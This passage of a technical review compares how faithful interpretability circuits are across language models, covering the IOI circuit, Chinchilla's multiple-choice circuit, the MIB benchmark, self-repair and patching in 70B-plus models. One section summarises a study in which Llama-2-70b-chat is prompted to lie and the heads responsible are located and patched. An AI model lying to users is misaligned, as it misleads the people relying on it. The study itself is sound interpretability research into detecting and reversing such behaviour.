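B and D pass when inserted, however the routes are joined, because their clean values already include the effects of A and C. They fail when run alone because they receive no signal. Every route from the prompt to the output goes through B or D, so together they form a cross-section of the circuit. A and C form another cross-section and would also pass when inserted, so a successful insertion doesn't show how much of the circuit lies before or after the inserted heads.

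Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a cross-section, which lies near the output because they chose components by their direct effects on the logits. If the routes are joined by OR, inserting B alone is enough to pass. Similarly, restoring name mover 9.9 alone has a large effect in GPT-2 small, although that head is not the whole circuit.

The Chinchilla patch is also a weak test of necessity. If the patched model gives the second question's letter, it has stopped giving the first's, unless the two letters are the same. But the inserted values favour the new letter, so they may outweigh other components that still support the old one. Replacing the 45 outputs with averages would have been a cleaner test.

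Running a set alone can also fail to show that the set is incomplete. Under OR, A and B pass both tests although half of the mechanism is missing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such cases in GPT-2 small by running three circuit-search methods with both noising and denoising. They classed edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as additive. In the circuits that ACDC found for the IOI task, OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, and AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. One would expect this if heads with the same function can substitute for one another.

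Across three tasks, removing circuits found with both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing circuits found with noising alone, yet the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. A faithfulness score can therefore stay about the same even when a search finds more of the mechanism.

### How the test changes the score

Even for one circuit in one model, the score depends heavily on how the experimenter measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

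- how finely to divide the model
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- whether to distinguish between token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to patch the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then retested the IOI circuit, changing these choices and some details of the calculation:

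| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Rises, to an average close to 150% |
| Use values from individual prompts instead of averages | Falls; the difference is statistically significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Falls |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Rises |
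| Compute a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Rises substantially |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John") | Higher than when the subject comes second |

The 150% figure comes from their post about the paper, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. It is the most troubling of these results because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating only nodes. Their test therefore left in place connections that the circuit does not include, such as those from the previous-token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues cut such connections, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This may be because the negative name movers no longer received the name movers' output, which normally causes them to suppress the name.

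The order of averaging matters because the circuit does much better on some prompts than on others. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues consider the second calculation more natural, but it becomes unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero, and the circuit scored over 10,000% on some prompts.

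Few individual prompts scored close to 100%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which the IOI circuit and the full model disagreed most, and found serious mismatches even on ordinary sentences from the original task.

The score also depends on how many prompts are used to compute the replacement averages. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with only about four prompts and got higher scores with larger samples. They suspect that averages over a few prompts are still biased toward particular wrong names, while larger samples remove the information more cleanly.

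The choice of replacement value can change a single component's measured importance severalfold. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a method that replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median component's importance by this measure was 33.0% of the value from mean ablation, 17.7% of the value from resampling and 11.1% of the value from zero ablation.

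The choice of replacement values would matter for any attempt to run the Chinchilla circuit alone. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. The circuit could still identify the sport when they replaced everything outside it with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used values from a prompt about a player of a different sport. Those values pushed the model towards the other sport, and values from a different multiple-choice question could push Chinchilla towards the wrong letter in the same way.

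### The ablation helps to define the task

Some of these differences arise because the ablation method changes the task the circuit has to perform. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is, while under mean ablation it only has to predict which name. Lieberum and colleagues similarly narrowed the task when they left out components that make Chinchilla answer with a letter at all.

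Miller and colleagues show this with two tiny tracr models. ACDC had seemed to recover the models' correct circuits poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts, largely because of how the comparison was set up. In one model, an edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length, so replacing the edge's value with one from another such input changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys the information. The original comparison counted every edge needed under zero ablation as correct, but tested searches that used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation as the search and made every method search over edges, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

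The circuits that a search finds are similarly sensitive to how the search is run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying the resampling, the averaging, the intervention and the pruning rule produced many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

### Newer standard measures

The benchmark *MIB* noted in 2025 that measures of circuit quality were "largely not standardized". It defines faithfulness as

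f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) puts the ablated model at 0 and the full model at 1. This removes one source of confusion, although the score still depends on the ablation and the prompts.

*MIB* then measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve (higher is better). The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). If f were 0.7 over half of the range and 1.3 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, which looks like perfect agreement, but CMD would be 0.3. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task. CMD also penalises leaving out components that work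 against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a research competition that adopted both measures.

CPR and CMD alone would not settle the comparison with Chinchilla, because they score a method that can produce circuits of many sizes, while each of the two older studies offers essentially one set of components. A fair comparison would also probably have to use IOI in both models, because GPT-2 small got only 6% of *MIB*'s simple multiple-choice questions right.

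Other recent work measures necessity separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests the model first with everything outside the circuit ablated, then with the circuit itself ablated. A perfect circuit gets a normalised score of 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a necessity score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every component under study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and all 75 of its circuits beat every random set.

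This necessity test is easier to run than the original completeness test, which requires a search over subsets, but it measures something different. Removing A and B from the OR example would leave the model working, so the test would reveal the missing route. In the AND case, removing A alone would break the behaviour, so A would pass the test even though three heads were missing.

Minimality scores are hard to compare across studies because they depend on what counts as a node. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a circuit with one node that does the whole task, a second that always outputs +1 and a third that always outputs −1. Removing only the second or only the third makes the answer wrong, so both count as necessary. If the two are treated as a single node, that node outputs zero and is clearly unnecessary. The same problem would affect a comparison between individual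 heads in GPT-2 small and whole MLPs in Chinchilla.

Researchers have not yet agreed on the best intervention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have few connections, found that activation patching gave good scores more easily than mean ablation, but mean ablation produced more satisfying and much more complete circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) more cautiously tests the same sets of heads by removal and by patching in both directions, which shows how much a result depends on the method.

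### What the comparison can establish

The Chinchilla study covers less of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced a chain of heads from the repeated name to the output, but left out the MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues did not explain how Chinchilla identifies the right option, and they say they had not validated every part of their circuit diagram.

The evidence of necessity is also weaker for the Chinchilla circuit. Wang and colleagues removed heads from the GPT-2 small circuit one at a time and in groups, which exposed some of its faults. Nobody removed Chinchilla's 45 components without inserting a competing answer, or checked whether each one was needed.

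GPT-2 small's name movers copied names in general, but the three-dimensional account of Chinchilla's correct letter heads held only partly on new labels, recovering a third to half of the loss with random letters. This comparison is looser than the other two because the account of GPT-2 small also worked less well when both names were repeated.

The two studies share no faithfulness score, so they cannot show whether faithfulness fell between GPT-2 small and Chinchilla. Running only Chinchilla's 45 components, with all others set to their average outputs, would probably give a very poor result, because the 45 would lose the earlier computation that identifies the correct option. That would mainly confirm that the team had found the final part of a circuit. It would not show that a complete circuit in Chinchilla, if someone found one, would be less faithful than the one in GPT-2 small.

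## Do circuits become less faithful as models grow?

Only studies that apply the same faithfulness measure to models of several sizes can answer this question, and they stop at 8 billion parameters. They show no loss of faithfulness up to that size on the indirect-object task. On multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's circuit scores worse than those of smaller models, but the comparison involves few models, and the search method or the task could explain the difference.

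### The indirect-object circuit in larger models

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, and their results suggested that it does something more complicated than GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path-patching analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the types of head that the smaller model uses. The main difference was in the negative name movers, which work against the right answer in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has one active head of this type, 19.1, which path patching ranked as the most important head. It attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model give the right answer.

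GPT-2 medium also uses much of this circuit for the Colored Objects task, in which the prompt describes three objects and asks for the colour of one. Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each task, 32 in total, and found that 25 of them served both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do on the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the way the circuit predicted. This is good evidence that the heads have the same roles in the larger model, though it is not a faithfulness score.

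Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints saved during training. They also measured how well the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models did the tasks, but searching those for circuits would have taken too much compute.

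Tigges and colleagues tested IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name. For each task, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. This sets the faithfulness threshold in advance, so a mechanism that is harder to capture should result in a larger circuit, not a lower score.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of nodes in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for Greater-Than. Differences in ability are unlikely to explain this, because all the models except the smallest generally finished training with about the same performance.

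However, each correlation uses six models at most and measures the number of nodes in a circuit rather than their share of the model. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLPs, while Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. A circuit could have ten times as many nodes in the larger model and still make up a smaller share of it.

The algorithm changed less than the circuit's size. Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI mechanism into three steps and measured how much the expected heads contributed to each. For example, they cut the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, the heads that write the answer, and compared the damage with that from cutting all the earlier heads' influence. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step, and the name movers for more than 70%. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, but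 the 160-million-parameter model did not. As in GPT-2 medium, the heads that suppress a name helped because they suppressed the incorrect one.

Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance did not drop. Circuits in the larger models changed less from one checkpoint to the next.

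For a simple task, the algorithm in a small model seems to be a good guide to a larger model of the same family, but researchers have to find the heads again. Tigges and colleagues warn that this may not hold for tasks that small models cannot do, because those tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

### Scores from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B

The benchmark *MIB* fixes the measure and lets faithfulness vary. The table gives its CMD scores, which measure the gap between circuit and model across circuits of many sizes (lower is better). All of them come from circuits that EAP-IG found:

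| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Simple multiple choice | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| School science questions, easy set | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard set | – | – | – | 0.22 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |

Most of the gaps exist because the smaller models do the task too poorly for a circuit to mean much. For arithmetic, the benchmark also leaves out Gemma and Qwen because they split numbers into separate digits.

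Llama, the largest model, has the best score on IOI, the only task with a score for all four models. But it does worse than the smaller models on the simple multiple-choice questions and the easy science questions. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so a difference of a few hundredths there means little.

A score of 0.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because CMD gives most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range it covers. A method whose circuits did nothing with 1% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would score about 0.015. Random circuits score about 0.75, which is roughly what the formula gives if circuits do nothing until every edge is restored.

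One percent of the edges in GPT-2 small is 329, by Conmy and colleagues' count, but in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, it is around 10,000. So although the scores show that a similar fraction of each model is enough for IOI, someone trying to understand the Llama circuit would have far more to explain.

Llama 3.1 8B is the largest model with a faithfulness score in any of these comparisons, and it has about a ninth as many parameters as Chinchilla 70B.

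### Could the search method be to blame?

A circuit can score badly because the search missed the right edges, even if a compact and faithful circuit exists. In *MIB*, changing the search method often changes the score more than changing the model does. On IOI in Qwen2.5 0.5B, EAP-IG scored 0.02, ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.15, and actually patching each edge scored 0.49.

Surprisingly, real patches did much worse than estimates of them. They take so long to run that *MIB* used fewer examples, which may have made the ranking noisier. They also test one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. In GPT-2 small, the same method scored 0.02 on IOI. *MIB* also trained a model to solve IOI with a known circuit, to check the edges directly. In that model, real patches had an AUC of 0.28, worse than random (0.44), while the best version of EAP-IG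 reached 0.81.

Newer methods have not settled the question, partly because few teams ran them on the larger models. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one entry combined the rankings from four methods and improved on the original benchmark's best multiple-choice score in Qwen, from 0.05 to 0.04, but it has no results for Gemma or Llama. Another entry, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly on IOI in Qwen (0.57) and on arithmetic in Llama (0.54). EAP-IG's score on arithmetic in Llama rounds to zero, so someone who tried only the path method might have concluded that Llama has no compact circuit for arithmetic.

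A third entry keeps only the edges whose scores have the same sign in repeated samples of the data. It scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. Its circuits had a CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve) of 1.22, so they seem to overshoot, on average favouring the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

With each model's best method from the original benchmark, the multiple-choice scores are 0.05 for Qwen, 0.06 for Gemma and 0.09 for Llama. Llama, the largest model, still has the worst score, but by a smaller margin than in the table above. For the easy science questions, choosing the best method does not narrow the gap between Gemma (0.04) and Llama (0.11).

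### Could the task be to blame?

Llama's EAP-IG scores range from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the hard science questions, a wider gap than between any two models on the same task. Researchers usually test larger models on harder tasks, because only larger models can do them. A survey of published circuits could therefore easily show faithfulness falling with model size when the drop is due to harder tasks.

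Accuracy alone doesn't explain which tasks are hard in this sense. Llama was about as accurate on the easy science questions (93%) as on addition (96%) and subtraction (88%), but its circuit for the science questions was much less faithful. The science questions also vary more. One circuit has to cover many subjects, each of which may require different knowledge, while every arithmetic prompt requires much the same calculation.

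Task differences do not explain why Llama scored worse than Gemma on the same easy science questions. That gap must come from the models or from how well the search works on them. It is hard to narrow down the cause further with only two models from different companies.

### Do larger circuits mean more spread-out mechanisms?

The third possibility is that larger models do spread a task over more components. The growth in circuit size across Pythia models is the most direct evidence for this. But a larger circuit may also contain parts that every task needs, or several separate mechanisms that the search has merged. Two studies from May 2026 are relevant to these alternatives.

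In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same parts of a circuit matter in most examples of a task (consistency) and whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others (specificity). They used two 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard science questions.

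They scored components on 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole heads and MLPs and again for individual MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP to compute the scores. To test specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost on 200 new examples.

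| Measure | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's list that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, and these behaved much like neurons.

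The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

The way the experiment divides the model explains some of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLPs. Each model has only 26 MLPs, so two circuits that each include most of them are almost certain to overlap. The other models have more heads, but most of the components their circuits shared were also MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components that belonged to all six circuits were MLPs. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the marker at the start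 of the text.

A circuit made of whole components can be faithful mainly because it includes machinery that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani argue that, for this reason, the overlap of 25 heads in 32 that Merullo and colleagues found between circuits might not reflect a shared algorithm. The objection is weaker here because the overlap involves only attention heads, and because Merullo and colleagues tested the shared mechanism directly by adjusting four heads.

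The five models are too close in size to show a trend, but Li and Subramani found that consistency changed with training. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of components that recurred across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Newer models are usually both larger and trained on more data, so a difference between an old small model and a new large one could come from training rather than size.

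### One circuit or several?

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt states that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and the model has to predict what box D contains.

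They wrote 32 versions of these tasks, changing the syntax (active or passive, for instance), the complexity (two people or three) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each version they found a circuit with EAP-IG from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's edges. They then ran the circuit on 200 prompts from another version of the same task. They counted a failure if the circuit did worse than the one found for that version by more than sampling noise could explain.

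| Model | IOI: works both ways | IOI: one way | IOI: neither | All tasks: both ways | All tasks: one way | All tasks: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 37 | 3 |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 worked both ways, 86 worked one way and 7 worked neither way. The IOI columns are the fairer comparison of model sizes, because 101 of the pairs are for entity binding and all of those come from the two larger models. With seven pairs per model, the IOI results show no trend with model size, and the problem already exists in GPT-2 small.

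When one circuit works on another's prompts but not the reverse, its mechanism may include the other's. A circuit for adding three numbers might contain everything needed for adding two. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts for the eighth item. The circuits for the two tasks still shared many edges, with an overlap of 0.41. Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer, since the median was 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

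Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two are clearly different. Yet the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit (0.92 and 0.60). Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

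A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness whether it contains one mechanism or two separate ones. This matters for size because a large circuit may be several compact ones merged together, in which case the prompts would need to be split up. Rai and colleagues tried to do this automatically by grouping prompts on which similar edges had high scores. Their method separated the versions in all seven pairs that had failed both ways, but for the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct from each other than circuits from random groups.

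### Does self-repair grow with scale?

Self-repair gives another reason to doubt searches that patch one component at a time. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They recorded each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token, replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its value from another prompt, and recorded the direct effects again.

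In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs also responded. Some of them normally lower the logit of the token that earlier layers promote, and they lowered it less once layer 18 no longer promoted it. At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that directly contributes 2 logits would lower the final logit by only 0.6, and a search with a threshold of 1 would discard the layer.

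The compensation was also quite predictable. For attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of self-repair, cannot be the general cause, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without it.

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead replaced single attention heads on ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 1 but the logit falls by only 0.4, self-repair is 0.6.

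Many late heads showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated when the head was removed, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy. It could offset most of a head's effect on one token and almost none of it on the next. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted how the output changed after removal.

Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation, which is not a component that anyone would think of as a backup. Let S be the factor by which the model divides the residual stream, and S′ the factor after the head's output is replaced. If nothing comes between the head and the final normalisation, the right token's logit changes by

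(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and all the remaining logits grow. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the right token leads another by 10 logits, the first term restores 0.2 logits of its lead. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. They describe this as a rough indication, and in places they call it 30% of self-repair, although they calculate it as a share of the direct effect.

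A few MLP neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one late head had its largest direct effects, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of that effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been offsetting the head's output and stopped doing so when the head was ablated, much as the late MLPs did in Chinchilla 7B.

According to both studies, searches should still find important components despite self-repair, because self-repair is usually incomplete and removing an important component still has some effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these stay near the top of the ranking even if self-repair hides much of their effect. This argument would be weaker for a model that spread a task more evenly across its components, because a search could more easily misrank components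 of similar importance.

Self-repair affects the search for a circuit more than the circuit's final faithfulness score. To measure faithfulness, experimenters run the circuit alone and fix the values of all components outside it, so those components cannot compensate.

None of this evidence shows that self-repair grows with scale. One of the most extreme cases is in the smallest model, GPT-2 small, where removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. That figure cannot be compared with the 70% in Chinchilla 7B, because the experiments removed different things and measured different quantities. Rushing and Nanda come closest to a fair comparison because they ran the same test on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They found self-repair in all of them and reported no increase with size. None of these experiments tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

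A model's family may matter more than its size. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream during normal runs. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appeared at different model sizes in these families, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers suspect that dropout in those two families prevents it.

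This correction happens without any patch, so it is not self-repair in the usual sense, but it does respond to patches. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network, though they caution that this may be a separate mechanism. Llama may therefore counteract a patch more than GPT-2 does for reasons unrelated to size, and much of what researchers know about how patches behave comes from GPT-2.

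## How has patching been used on models of 70 billion parameters or more since Chinchilla?

Most published patching on models this large since 2023 has used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five studies from 2023 to 2025 patched 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama, and one repeated its experiments on a 405-billion-parameter version. Like Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so a search over all their heads covers 5,120 heads.

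### From five layers to 46 heads

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) published *Localizing Lying in Llama*, a patching study of LLaMA-2-70b-chat, four months after the Chinchilla study. They asked the model whether simple statements were true, and used the system prompt to instruct it to be honest in one run and to lie in another. They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens. With the lying prompt alone, the model answered 2% of the questions correctly. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised this to 63%, more than patching any other block of five layers.

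To narrow the search, they patched all 320 heads in those layers except one, and repeated this for each head. Leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered the accuracy. Patching only those 46 gave an accuracy of 83% on the full set of scientific statements, compared with 64% for patching all 320. Some of the other heads may make the honest answer less likely.

The search measured accuracy on 50 statements, so it counted a head only if leaving it out changed at least one answer. It could easily have missed heads with small effects or heads whose function other heads can take over. The 46 heads also transferred unevenly to other topics. With the original pair of prompts, patching them gave 72.1% accuracy on statements about companies but only 40.2% on inventions and 46.0% on chemical elements. With a different lying prompt, the patched model matched the honestly prompted model on two topics.

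A separate test supports the choice of layers. Campbell and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the heads' outputs to tell true statements from false ones. In the early and middle layers, many classifiers trained on the honest prompt also worked on the lying prompt, but after about layer 23 many gave the opposite answer. This is consistent with the model first computing whether the statement is true and then reversing the result.

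### Patching every head

The Chinchilla team patched only the 45 components with the largest direct effects. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) patched every head in Llama 3 70B, one at a time. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern of arbitrary tokens, either ABA or ABB, and the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

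One pair of prompts separated a token's role from its identity. An example might read "lamp, river, lamp" in one prompt and "river, lamp, lamp" in the other. Both end in "lamp", but the last word repeats the first word in one prompt and the second in the other. If a head represents the role, patching its output should make the model follow the other prompt's pattern. Another pair kept the pattern and swapped the tokens in the final example, which identified heads that carry the tokens themselves.

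Yang and colleagues found heads in early layers that mark each token's role, heads in middle layers that predict the next role, and heads in later layers that retrieve the token with that role. Logit attribution would have missed the early heads because they act at the ends of the examples rather than at the final token.

To check whether the heads are necessary, the team ablated them cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, on 20 prompts not used in the search. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control test, it fell to zero only after the team had removed almost all the heads. But the controls were the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which makes the contrast look stronger than a comparison with random heads would. The outputs of the early and middle heads also kept some information about the particular tokens, so the roles are not completely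 abstract.

Follow-up work has used smaller models. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three groups of heads in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the ABA pattern was 17% after one example, but copying in the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples raised it to 88%. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports role-marking heads in the first layer of its authors' own model.

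In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models do arithmetic, down to the level of single neurons. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", mainly in Llama 3 8B, and repeated the main experiments in Llama 3 70B. In both models, a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final token, where the middle and late MLPs produce the answer. A small share of the neurons in those MLPs is enough to produce it. For example, one neuron in the 8B model responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

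Many neurons of this kind can together favour the right answer, though no single one calculates it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing neurons whose patterns matched a given prompt. In both Llama models, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. The 96% faithfulness they report is for the smaller model's circuit, and the score for Llama 3 70B may differ.

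### Heads that have to be patched together

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 70B picks an item from a list, such as the only fruit. They copied an attention head's query at the last token from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. If the query represents "is this a fruit?", the head should attend to the fruit in the new list.

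Individual heads did this, but patching one was often too weak to change the model's answer. Other heads continued to look for a vehicle, and backup mechanisms could counteract the patch. The team therefore trained a mask that chose which heads to patch together. For each head, the new query was

q = m × q_source + (1 − m) × q_destination

where m is 1 if the mask selects the head and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusted all the mask values jointly to raise the logit of the target item, with a penalty that kept the number of selected heads small.

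The mask for picking an object selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total. Patching their queries made the model choose the target item in 86.3% of 512 test cases. The same heads also worked for picking out a person by profession (83.6%) but not for finding a word that rhymes (4.1%).

Sen Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the model needed these heads by letting the heads attend only to the start-of-text marker. Accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. On questions that asked how many items fitted the description, accuracy was still 89.8% after they blocked the heads found for that task, so the model must rely largely on something else to answer those questions.

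The order of the prompt mattered even more. Transferring the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list, because the model could check each item while reading the list and store the result at that item's tokens. To test this, the team inserted the stored result at a wrong item's tokens, and the model chose that item. Multiple-choice questions usually come before their options, as they did in the Chinchilla study, so a similar mechanism might help explain how Chinchilla's content gatherers identify the right option, although nobody has tested this.

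### Following a story through 405 billion parameters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) patched the whole residual stream at chosen tokens, one layer at a time. They studied Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The task is to state what one of them believes a container holds.

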